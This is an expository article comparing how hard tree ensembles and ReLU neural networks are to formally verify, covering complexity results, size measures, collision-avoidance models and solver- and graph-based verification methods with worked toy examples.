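# How hard tree ensembles and neural networks are to verify: benchmarks, scaling and comparisons at matched accuracy

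## Tree ensembles, neural networks and what a verifier is asked

Formally verifying a machine-learning model means proving that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated region, or finding an input for which the condition fails. Testing runs the model on a finite list of inputs, but a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. A verifier, the program that does the verification, therefore has to analyze the model's structure.

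Researchers have built verifiers for both tree ensembles and neural networks, two widely used families of models. Tree ensembles add up the outputs of many decision trees. Practitioners tend to prefer them for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, as *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes. Neural networks are the usual choice for images and language. A common view is that tree ensembles are faster to verify. Testing that view requires specifying precisely what each model computes and what the verifier has to decide.

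### Tree ensembles: constant on boxes

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each internal node compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold (is x1 below 0.5?) and sends the input left or right. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Some trees test several features in a single node, but ensembles seldom use them, partly because they take more computation to build (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, 2015).

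When each test in a tree uses a single feature, the inputs that reach a leaf form a box, a region with a lower and an upper bound on each feature, where a bound may be infinite. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes these boxes by walking down from the root. The root's box is the whole input space, and each test tightens one bound on one feature. The leaf boxes of a single tree never overlap, and together they fill the space.

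A tree ensemble with B trees computes f(x) = t1(x) + … + tB(x). With two classes, the sign of this score determines the class. With more, each class has its own score and the model picks the highest. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the results. Gradient boosting trains the trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and usually produces shallower trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani observe in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) that these differences in training make little difference to a verifier, because the trained models compute the same kind of sum, except that a random forest divides it by the number of trees.

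Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. A leaf combination is a choice of one leaf from each tree such that some input reaches all of them. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) calls this an "output configuration". The inputs that reach every leaf in a combination form the intersection of the leaves' boxes, which is also a box, and the ensemble's output is constant on it.

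Many choices of leaves fail this test. In an example from Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, one tree outputs 1 only when x is at most 0 and another outputs 3 only when x is above 5, so no input produces both outputs. Chen and colleagues proved that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common point, so a verifier can do the check quickly by testing leaves in pairs.

### ReLU networks: linear on pieces

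A ReLU network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of that name, calls a neuron active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. If every neuron's state is fixed, each max equals either z or 0, so the network's output is a linear function of its input.

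Such a function is piecewise linear, which Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines as dividing the input space into finitely many separate sets, with one linear formula on each. The pieces of a ReLU network have flat faces that may lie at any angle, while the sides of a tree's boxes run parallel to the axes. The network is continuous, because neighbouring formulas agree where their pieces meet. A tree ensemble's output jumps at the border of a box, so, as Chen and colleagues remark, verification techniques for networks do not carry over directly to trees.

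Two small models, each taking features x1 and x2, illustrate the difference. The ensemble has two trees. T1 outputs −1 if x1 < 0.5 and +2 otherwise, and T2 outputs +1 if x2 < 0.3 and −1 otherwise. The network has two hidden neurons and computes 3·ReLU(x1 − 0.5) − ReLU(x2 − 0.3). The thresholds are the same, so both models divide the plane into the same four regions.

| Region | Ensemble's score | Network's score |
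|---|---|---|
| x1 < 0.5 and x2 < 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 < 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.3 | −2 | −(x2 − 0.3) |
| x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 < 0.3 | 3 | 3(x1 − 0.5) |
| x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.3 | 1 | 3(x1 − 0.5) − (x2 − 0.3) |

At the input (0.7, 0.2) the ensemble scores 3 and the network scores 0.6. The regions match only because each of these neurons depends on a single feature. A neuron that depended on x1 + x2 would divide the plane diagonally, which no single-feature test can do.

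### Properties and local robustness

A property pairs an input region with an output condition. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes it as an implication: if x lies in the set X, then f(x) lies in the set Y. One well-known property comes from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, in which neural networks score the possible manoeuvres and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and one's own aircraft is fast.

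Researchers most often study local robustness. A model is locally robust at an input x0 if no change of size at most epsilon alters the predicted class. Size usually means the largest change to any single feature, so the input region is a box centred on x0. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that robustness must fail at inputs right beside a boundary between classes, and every classifier that uses more than one class has such inputs. Researchers therefore check robustness at chosen inputs, typically a test set. A model's certified accuracy at a stated epsilon is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness.

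A model's robustness is separate from how hard it is to verify. Kantchelian and colleagues measured the smallest input change that flips the predicted class on a handwritten-digit task. Tree ensembles were the most brittle of the models they compared, which included a small deep neural network. A brittle model may still be quick to verify because the verifier finds counterexamples quickly.

For both families, verifying a property can be reduced to checking whether the minimum of an output over a region is positive. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) add a last layer to the network so that the property holds exactly when the new output is positive throughout the region. The toy example already has this form, since its property is that the score stays positive around (0.7, 0.2).

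With epsilon at 0.15, the first feature ranges from 0.55 to 0.85 and the second from 0.05 to 0.35. T1 outputs +2 throughout, since x1 never drops below 0.5, while T2 can output either of its values. The region therefore meets only two leaf combinations, and their scores, 3 and 1, are enough to prove that the property holds.

In the network, the first neuron receives between 0.05 and 0.35, so it is active everywhere in the region and the verifier can treat it as a linear formula. The second receives between −0.25 and 0.05. A neuron whose input can be negative or positive within the region is unstable, and the verifier may have to treat both cases:

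- With the second neuron inactive, the score is 3(x1 − 0.5), which is at least 0.15.
- With it active, the lowest score is 3 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.10, at the corner (0.55, 0.35).

The network's minimum is therefore 0.10, and the property holds here too.

At epsilon 0.25 both features can cross their thresholds, so all four rows of the table are reachable. The point (0.46, 0.4) lies within the region, and the ensemble scores −2 there, which violates the property. In the network both neurons are now unstable, and the minimum score falls to −0.15 when x2 is 0.45 and x1 is at most 0.5. The point (0.46, 0.4) also violates the network's property, with a score of −0.10.

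### Holds, violated or undecided

A verification run can end with "holds", or with "violated" and a counterexample, which is an input from the region that breaks the output condition. It can also end undecided, because time ran out or the method could not reach a conclusion. The time limit is part of the problem a verifier is given. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), on the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. The same definition works for trees if an ensemble replaces the network.

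In practice, a verifier is asked whether a counterexample to the property exists. VNN-LIB, the competition's file format, describes a counterexample through constraints on inputs and outputs, and the property holds exactly when no input satisfies them all. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the model on it, but a report of "holds" on its own can't be checked this way. So when two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation.

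Four general techniques do most of the work of finding the answer:

- Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear function under linear constraints, where some variables may take only whole-number values. Kantchelian and colleagues use 0-or-1 variables for an ensemble's threshold tests, and Bunel and colleagues describe an encoding with one such variable for each ReLU.
- SMT solving, short for satisfiability modulo theories, decides whether any values satisfy a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) writes the ensemble's score as nested if-then-else expressions for such a solver.
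- Abstract interpretation runs the model on a whole set of inputs at once. A simple shape such as a box stands in for the set, and the result is an output range that is sure to contain the true one.
- Branch and bound splits a problem into parts, bounds the output on each part and discards the parts that the bounds settle. In a network, the usual split takes an unstable neuron and treats it once as active and once as inactive, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) explains.

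A verifier is sound if it returns "holds" only for properties that do hold. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated"; an incomplete verifier may return "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as the ability to prove every true property.

A small network from Bunel and colleagues shows how a sound method can return "unknown". Its two inputs range from −2 to 2. One hidden ReLU neuron receives x1 + x2, the other receives −(x1 + x2), and the output is minus the sum of their values. The verifier must prove that the output stays above −5. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a range of 0 to 4, so its lower bound on the output is −8, which is too weak to prove the property. But the two neurons are never active together, so the true minimum is −4. Splitting on the sign of x1 +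 x2 finds this minimum and proves the property.

Simple bounds can also be too loose for tree ensembles. Adding up the lowest leaf value of every tree gives a sound lower bound, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use as a quick first check. This bound is lower than the ensemble's true minimum whenever no single input reaches all those leaves, and the verifier then has to check combinations of leaves that an input can reach. Exact verification is NP-complete for both tree ensembles and neural networks, so even a complete verifier can exceed any practical time limit and leave an instance undecided.

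A proof also holds only for the arithmetic that the verifier assumes. Szász and colleagues stress that network verifiers analyze an ideal model with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change a result. Users could not specify the number type in version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format, but *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds explicit number types.

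Speed aside, a verifier may be able to match the arithmetic of a tree ensemble more easily than that of a neural network. An ensemble's arithmetic consists of threshold comparisons and one sum per output, usually with a simple final step. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built their verifier, VoTE, to use the same number format as the libraries that trained the models, so that it reproduces the libraries' rounding errors. Doing the same for a large network on a graphics processor would be much harder.

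### What "easier to verify" could mean

Neither toy model is easier by number of cases, since each needs two at epsilon 0.15 and up to four at 0.25. Each case takes less work for the ensemble, because the verifier only reads off a constant, while for the network it minimises a linear function over a region. Whether that saving matters in a model with hundreds of trees or thousands of neurons depends mostly on how many cases the verifier has to visit, which can't be determined from an example with two features.

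The idea that trees are easier to verify has some early support, but from a single tree rather than an ensemble. According to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to play the video game Pong, extracted a decision tree from it and verified properties of the tree within seconds. Chen and colleagues show that one tree's robustness can be verified in time proportional to its number of nodes, but this guarantee does not extend to ensembles in general.

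"Easier" might mean less time per instance, fewer undecided instances at a given time limit, or the ability to verify larger models. In each case, the result depends on which ensemble is compared with which network. Ten shallow trees will almost certainly be quicker to verify than a deep image classifier, but the proof is of little use if the trees do the task badly. In 2019 Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found no established benchmark that compared different kinds of model on both accuracy and verification. A fair test would take an ensemble and a network that perform the same task equally well, check the same properties on both under the same time limit, and measure how many instances the verifiers decide for each model and how quickly.

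## Model size as a measure of difficulty

Size is the easiest stand-in for difficulty because researchers can measure it without running a verifier. The usual measures for a tree ensemble are the number of trees, depth (the most tests on any path from root to leaf), and the numbers of leaves, distinct thresholds and features. For a neural network, they are the number of layers, width (neurons per layer), the number of parameters (weights and biases) and input dimension (the number of features). If a simple combination of these numbers determined how hard a model is to verify, researchers could compare an ensemble and a network of equal size by that measure, without matching their accuracy. Complexity theory shows which of the numbers matter, at least in the worst case.

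### Why verification is NP-complete for both families

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the counterexample is the evidence. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them could be used to solve them all in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect no such algorithm exists.

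To prove that a new problem is this hard, one shows that it can express a problem already known to be this hard. For both trees and networks, the known problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause, such as "a or not-b or c", has three variables, any of which may be negated.

Kantchelian and colleagues turn each clause into a small tree. The tree tests the clause's three variables in turn, treating a feature above 0.5 as "true". Only one path makes the clause false, and its leaf holds minus the total number of clauses. Every other leaf holds +1. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies them all scores 13, while an input that makes any clause false scores at most −13 + 12 = −1. Some input therefore has a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution.

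The trees in this proof have depth three, four leaves each and one threshold per feature, so verification can be hard even when these numbers are small. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, report that hardness begins at depth two. This is because a tree with two tests can represent a two-variable clause, and finding the largest number of such clauses that can be true together is also NP-hard.

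Katz and colleagues build a network from the same problem. If q1, q2 and q3 are the values of a clause's three terms, each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these values for all the clauses, and the verifier must determine whether the sum can reach the number of clauses.

A network's inputs are real numbers, though, so the proof must also exclude values between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the original argument fails at this step, although they did not doubt its conclusion. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add neurons that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. An input of 0.5 gives 0, so it is wrongly accepted. Requiring the result to equal ε would leave only 0 and 1.

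Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that evidence for a "yes" is quick to check. A counterexample might need too many digits, so they instead use the state of each ReLU, active or inactive, as the evidence. Once these states are fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The same holds for ensembles with a fixed number of trees, since 5 trees with L leaves each have at most L⁵ leaf combinations.

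Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is hard in the worst case even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to every input region that contains an open set, however small, so shrinking epsilon doesn't remove the worst cases.

### What makes an ensemble hard

A single tree of any size is easy to verify with the algorithm of Chen and colleagues. The algorithm computes the distance from an input x0 to the box of every leaf that predicts a different class, and if none of those boxes lies within epsilon, the tree is robust at x0. A tree with a million leaves needs at most a million distance computations, each taking one pass over the features. Chen and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any single feature, and Wang and colleagues extended the method to other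 measures.

In principle, one can rewrite any ensemble as a single tree and run the same algorithm on it. Each leaf of that tree would be a combination of leaves from the original trees, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. The difficulty of verification therefore depends mainly on how the trees interact.

Trees of depth one, called decision stumps, hardly interact. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) groups the stumps by the feature they test, which splits the ensemble's score into a sum of one-feature functions. When the region is a box, each feature can vary independently, so the verifier minimises each function separately and adds the results. For T stumps this takes time proportional to T log T, mostly for sorting thresholds. The earlier toy example is an ensemble of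 two such stumps. At epsilon 0.25 each stump can fall to −1, and the ensemble's true minimum is their sum, −2.

This shortcut depends on how one measures the size of a change. If the limit applies to the sum of all changes (the L1 norm) or to straight-line distance (L2), the attacker has a total budget to divide among the features. Wang and colleagues prove that verifying stumps is then NP-complete, because it can encode the knapsack problem of choosing items with enough total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a stump on its own feature, and crossing the stump's threshold uses an amount of the budget equal to the item's weight and lowers the score by the item's value. If the limit is on the number of features that may change (L0), the problem is easy again, because the verifier can rank the features by the damage each can do and take the worst few. Verifying the same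 ensemble can therefore be easy for one property and NP-complete for another, a difference that no measure of model size reflects.

Deeper trees can also be easy to verify if their thresholds are far enough apart. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro et al., 2023) gives an example in which two trees test the same feature, one at 10 and the other at 12. The input's value is 11, and an attacker can shift it by up to 2. The attacker can fool the first tree by lowering the value to 10 or the second by raising it above 12, but not both at once, so checking each tree separately overstates what the attacker can do. A third tree tests the feature at 17, which is more than 4 away from 12. This conflict can't arise between the second and third trees because no single input can be pushed across both thresholds.

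A tree ensemble is "large-spread" if any two trees that test the same feature use thresholds more than twice epsilon apart. An attack on one tree then never interferes with an attack on another. If a large-spread ensemble decides by majority vote and has N nodes in m trees, verifying it takes time proportional to N + m log m. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, extends the idea to boosted trees, where verification takes polynomial time for box-shaped regions but is NP-hard for other norms.

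Ordinary training does not space thresholds out like this, so for majority-vote ensembles the group trains a normal ensemble and then prunes it, which lowers its accuracy somewhat. Still, the result helps explain why some ensembles are hard to verify. A large number of trees makes verification hard only when the trees constrain one another. In the hard ensembles of Kantchelian and colleagues, all the trees use the same threshold, 0.5, so trees that share a feature constrain one another as tightly as possible.

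### Features and layers

In both families, the number of features appears as an exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple algorithm that lists every linear piece of a network, one layer at a time. Each of the n neurons in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary. With d features, these boundaries cut the input space into a number of pieces that grows like n^d. Within each piece, the second layer's inputs are linear in the network's inputs, so the second layer's neurons cut the piece again in the same way. After H hidden layers there are on the order of n^(Hd) pieces, and the algorithm solves a linear program on each.

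Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no method can have a running time that is exponential in d alone and otherwise grows like a fixed power of the network's size. Their proof takes the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes, one of each colour, in a graph with k colours, and expresses it as a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs. For any fixed number of layers, the exponent on the network's size has to grow in proportion to d, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT has no algorithm substantially faster than exponential.

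A similar count works for tree ensembles, whose thresholds divide the input space into a grid. Each tree's output is constant within a grid cell, so inputs can reach at most as many combinations of leaves as there are cells. K thresholds spread over d features give at most (K/d + 1)^d cells. If d is fixed, verification therefore takes polynomial time, regardless of the number of trees or their depth.

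An exponent that grows with d looks unavoidable for trees too, since an ensemble can express the same graph problem. Each of k features selects one node of its colour, and each pair of features has a tree that outputs 1 if the two selected nodes are connected and 0 otherwise. The score reaches k(k − 1)/2 only if all the selected nodes are connected to each other. The exponent has a large effect in practice. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 features, and a region with just one threshold on each feature can have 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

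With few features, however, tree ensembles can be easier to verify than networks. An ensemble with one feature and K thresholds has at most K + 1 constant pieces, so a verifier can try them all. Froese and colleagues show that a network with one input is still NP-hard to verify if it may have many layers. Trees only add their outputs, whereas each layer of a network transforms the output of the previous layer. Two neurons can fold an interval in half, so 50 layers of two neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ linear pieces, about 10¹⁵, from a single input, while an ensemble with 100 thresholds on one feature has at most 101 pieces. This is the clearest theoretical advantage that trees have, though it applies to the worst case, and trained networks needn't behave like repeated folds.

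### Why two NP-complete problems can differ in practice

NP-completeness describes how the hardest instances behave as size grows without limit. It does not determine how common those instances are or how large a model must be before they become impractical to solve. Algorithms that need 2^n and 2^(n/100) steps are both exponential, but at n = 300 the first needs about 10⁹⁰ steps and the second needs 8. The proofs also allow a problem of size n to grow to any fixed power of n when it is translated into another problem, which can make a feasible computation infeasible.

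Trained models may also be very different from the models in the proofs. After proving their theorem, Kantchelian and colleagues remark that ensembles produced by ordinary training might be easy to attack in practice.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that small random errors in a network's weights do not guarantee easy verification. This matters because hard instances might have depended on delicately balanced weights, which such errors would upset. The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas in which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The network's highest output is then well above or well below the threshold in the property, by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of clauses. The total effect of the noise grows at the same rate, but at a noise level of 2⁻¹¹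 (about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1) it is almost always too small to change the answer. The theorem covers networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added, and Soltanalian states that it does not show typical trained networks to be hard.

Real networks have proved easier to verify than the worst case. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, but splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of the rest. One property took 23,940 splits over 42 networks, or about 570 per network. Another took 548,496 splits on a single network of the same size and architecture, almost a thousand times as many per network.

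### Counting the pieces of two collision-avoidance models

Researchers have built both neural networks and tree ensembles for the collision-avoidance task, which allows a concrete comparison of size. Each network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons in 6 hidden layers, or 50 per layer if evenly divided. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, sampled the networks' decisions and trained boosted ensembles to imitate them. Each ensemble has 200 trees of depth 10 and reproduces over 95% of the decisions on held-out samples.

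They used the CatBoost library, which by default applies the same test to every node at a given level of a tree. A tree of depth 10 therefore has 10 distinct tests, and 200 trees have at most 2,000 thresholds. The number of cells is largest when the thresholds are spread evenly across the 5 features, with 400 on each. That gives 401 intervals per feature and 401⁵ cells, about 10¹³. There are 1,024²⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf from each tree, so almost all of these combinations are impossible, meaning that no single input reaches every leaf in them.

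For the network, 50 flat boundaries divide 5-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces (the sum of the binomial coefficients "50 choose i" for i from 0 to 5). Six layers give at most the sixth power of that number.

| Measure | Ensemble | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Trees × depth, or width × layers | 2,000 | 300 |
| Leaves, or weights and constants | 204,800 | 13,305 |
| Leaf choices, or ReLU states, ignoring overlap | about 10⁶⁰² | about 10⁹⁰ |
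| Upper bound on constant or linear pieces | about 10¹³ | about 1.8 × 10³⁸ |

The ensemble is larger than the network in the first three rows and smaller in the last. The last row is the most relevant to verification, but it doesn't rank the models by difficulty either, because both figures are upper bounds. The trained network may have far fewer than 10³⁸ pieces, and neither bound accounts for how many pieces a verifier can discard at once.

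The ensemble's bound is low enough to make brute force feasible for even the worst property. At a billion tree evaluations per second, a program could try every cell in about 24 days. The network's bound doesn't guarantee this, but that doesn't mean the network is hard to verify.

Most properties also cover only part of the input space. If the ensemble's thresholds were evenly spaced, a box spanning 2% of each feature's range would contain about 8 thresholds per feature and at most 9⁵ = 59,049 cells. For the network, the corresponding count is the number of neurons that are unstable within the box. Such counts are probably better guides to difficulty than the size of the whole model, but they depend on both the model and the property, and obtaining them requires analysing the region.

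### Is there an exchange rate?

Neither the number of trees times their depth nor a network's width times its number of layers tracks verification difficulty within its own model family. The two products therefore cannot be used to match a tree ensemble with an equally difficult neural network.

For 2,000 stumps, the number of trees times their depth is the same as for 200 trees of depth 10, but a verifier can check the stumps over a box-shaped region by sorting. Rearranging the neural network's 300 neurons into a single hidden layer would reduce the upper bound on its number of linear pieces from 10³⁸ to about 2 × 10¹⁰.

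Measured times show the same problem. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked the robustness of a boosted ensemble and a random forest on handwritten digits. Both had 75 trees of depth 5, so trees times depth was 375 for each. The boosted ensemble took 2 seconds in total, while the random forest took over two hours and left 84 images undecided at a limit of 60 seconds per image. Part of the gap may come from the number of different threshold tests in each tree. A depth-5 tree has up to 31, but only 5 if all nodes at the same level share one, as in CatBoost's default trees.

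Replacing the products with better measures, such as the number of distinct thresholds or the bound on the number of pieces, would fix some of these cases, but it would still leave out the effect of the property being verified. A network's neuron count can also change without changing the function it computes. For example, replacing a value z with the equal expression max(0, z) − max(0, −z) adds two ReLUs.

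Comparing how large an ensemble and a network must be to compute the same function would be more principled, but the two can match exactly only on constant functions, because an ensemble's output changes in jumps and a network's changes continuously. The size needed for an approximation depends on the function. A network needs very few neurons to draw a diagonal boundary between two classes, while an ensemble has to approximate the boundary with a staircase, which takes more thresholds the more precise it is. Trees can represent sharp steps along single features directly, but a network has to approximate them with steep ramps.

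No general rule for converting between tree ensemble size and neural network size is defensible. Researchers could estimate a conversion for a particular task by training both models until they perform equally well, but they could then time the verifiers on the two models directly, without converting sizes.

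## How verifiers for tree ensembles search

To prove that an ensemble's score stays positive in a region, a verifier has to show that no leaf combination there scores zero or less. Checking every combination individually is feasible only for small models, so verifiers try to check many at once. They have four main methods: passing the ensemble to a general-purpose solver, merging trees into groups, splitting the input region, and searching the most promising combinations first.

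The two-tree ensemble from earlier becomes a better test case with a third tree. T3 outputs +3 if x1 < 0.6. Otherwise it outputs +1 if x2 < 0.5 and −2 if x2 ≥ 0.5. The three trees together give these scores:

| | x2 < 0.3 | 0.3 ≤ x2 < 0.5 | x2 ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 < 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 ≤ x1 < 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| x1 ≥ 0.6 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

The property is again that the score stays positive around (0.7, 0.2). At epsilon 0.25, x1 ranges from 0.45 to 0.95 and x2 from −0.05 to 0.45, so no input in the region reaches T3's −2 leaf. The lowest score in the region is 1, so the property holds.

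The quick check from earlier, adding up the lowest reachable leaf of each tree, gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which proves nothing. The sum combines T1's −1 leaf, which requires x1 < 0.5, with T3's +1 leaf, which requires x1 ≥ 0.6, so no input can reach both. Every method below has to rule out that pair, and the methods differ mainly in how much work they do before doing so.

### Handing the ensemble to a solver

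Kantchelian and colleagues translate the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and run a commercial solver on it. The solver finds the nearest input that the ensemble assigns to a different class, without needing a fixed epsilon. The property holds for any epsilon smaller than the distance to that input.

The program has a 0-or-1 variable for each distinct test. The example needs four: a is 1 if x1 < 0.5, b is 1 if x1 < 0.6, c is 1 if x2 < 0.3, and d is 1 if x2 < 0.5. Trees that use the same test share its variable. Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf. T1 and T2 have one test each, so their leaf variables are a, 1 − a, c and 1 − c. For T3, u, v and w are the variables for the leaves +3, +1 and −2.

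Constraints tie these variables together:

- Tests on the same feature must agree. Any x1 below 0.5 is also below 0.6, so a ≤ b. Likewise, c ≤ d.
- The input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so u + v + w = 1.
- The leaf must match the tests above it. T3's root test gives u = b. Its lower test gives v ≤ d ≤ 1 − w, which excludes the +1 leaf when x2 ≥ 0.5 and the −2 leaf when x2 < 0.5. These are inequalities because an input with x1 < 0.6 never gets to the lower test.
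- The class must change. The score works out to 1 − 3a + 2c + 3u + v − 2w, and it must be at most 0.

The program minimises the distance from the original input, which the test variables also determine. Lowering x1 from 0.7 to below 0.6 takes a change of 0.1, and lowering it below 0.5 takes another 0.1, so the change to x1 is 0.1a + 0.1b. The change to x2 is 0.3 − 0.1c − 0.2d, which equals 0 if x2 stays below 0.3, 0.1 if it rises to 0.3, and 0.3 if it rises to 0.5. To measure the largest change to any feature, the program adds a variable r that must be at least as large as both expressions, and minimises r.

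The solver then uses branch and bound. It first allows a, b, c and d to take fractional values, which leaves a linear program whose optimum can't exceed the true distance. In the example this optimum is 0.2, with a, b and d equal to one half. This solution is half in T3's +3 leaf and half in its −2 leaf, but a real input reaches only one leaf of a tree.

Since 0.2 is less than 0.25, the property is still undecided, and the solver branches on d. With d = 1, the −2 leaf can't be reached and the score can't fall to 0, so this branch has no solution. With d = 0, x2 must be at least 0.5, and the nearest counterexample is (0.7, 0.5), which has a score of −1 and is at a distance of 0.3. This distance is greater than 0.25, so the property holds at epsilon 0.25.

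A finished run gives the exact distance and a counterexample at that distance. The distance is exact up to a small numerical margin, because getting below a threshold requires moving slightly past it. Kantchelian and colleagues use a margin of 0.0001, about the size of the solver's tolerance.

This approach is slow because the fractional relaxation is loose, not because of the program's size, which is proportional to the ensemble's. When Chen and colleagues solved only the relaxed program for boosted ensembles on nine data sets, the average distances were between an eighth and a third of the exact ones. The solver has to branch many times to close a gap that large.

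Stopping the solver early also saves little time. Devos and colleagues ran this encoding for 114 hours in total, and stopping each run once the solver's lower bound was at least 80% of its upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. Kantchelian and colleagues trained an ensemble of 1,000 trees to resist attacks, and the solver was still branching on it after a day.

The encoding can measure distance by the number of features changed, the sum of the changes, straight-line distance or the largest single change. It also accepts linear constraints on the test variables, for example that exactly one of several yes-or-no features is true. But it has no variables for the feature values, so a condition such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1 would require adding them.

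SMT solvers accept such conditions directly. In *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) write each tree as a logical formula. T1 becomes "(x1 < 0.5 and W1 = −1) or (x1 ≥ 0.5 and W1 = 2)", where W1 is the tree's output. The user can then add any condition the solver's language can express, including conditions on several inputs at once.

Verifiers for tree ensembles first remove branches that the question rules out, because a solver would often take too long on the full formula. If the solver still runs out of time, the verifier splits the input region at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable and tries each half separately. An interrupted run can therefore still give definite answers for parts of the region.

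### Merging trees into groups

Chen and colleagues build a graph instead of using a solver. The graph has a vertex for each leaf that an input in the region can reach, and an edge between two leaves if their boxes overlap. Boxes from the same tree never overlap, so the graph for an ensemble of K trees is K-partite, meaning that its vertices divide into K parts with no edges inside any part.

A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. Because boxes that overlap in pairs also share a common point, a clique with one leaf from each tree is the same thing as a leaf combination. Verification then means finding the clique with the lowest total. (Chen and colleagues look for the highest total in favour of the wrong class, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.)

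The example's graph has six vertices, two for each tree. Of the 12 possible edges, only the one between T1's −1 leaf and T3's +1 leaf is missing. This leaves six cliques of three, and the lowest total among them is 1.

Listing every clique takes too long for a large ensemble, so the algorithm works in levels. At each level it divides the trees into small groups, lists the cliques in each group, and replaces each clique with one vertex that represents the intersection of its leaves' boxes. This intersection is also a box, so the next level can test for overlaps in the same way. At any level, adding up the lowest value in each group gives a lower bound on the ensemble's score.

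How much a merge improves the bound depends on which trees it combines. T1 and T2 test different features, so every leaf of T1 overlaps every leaf of T2. Merging them gives four vertices with totals of 0, −2, 3 and 1. Adding T3's lowest leaf to the lowest total, −2, gives a bound of −1, the same as before the merge. Merging T1 and T3 instead removes the impossible pair of leaves and leaves totals of 2, 5 and 3. Adding T2's lowest leaf, −1, to the lowest total, 2, gives a bound of 1, which proves the property. The published algorithm groups trees in their stored order, so it would start with T1 and T2 and need a second level of merging.

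Chen and colleagues also describe a slightly stronger bound that checks overlaps between neighbouring trees in the list. It doesn't help in the example, because T1 and T3 aren't neighbours.

A verifier can stop after any level and still have a valid lower bound. Adding up the groups' lowest values assumes that every vertex in one group overlaps every vertex in the others. This may include combinations that no input can reach, but it never leaves out a real one, so the total is never above the true minimum. Each further level removes some impossible combinations, so the bound rises or stays the same. Once all the trees are in one group, only real combinations remain and the bound is exact.

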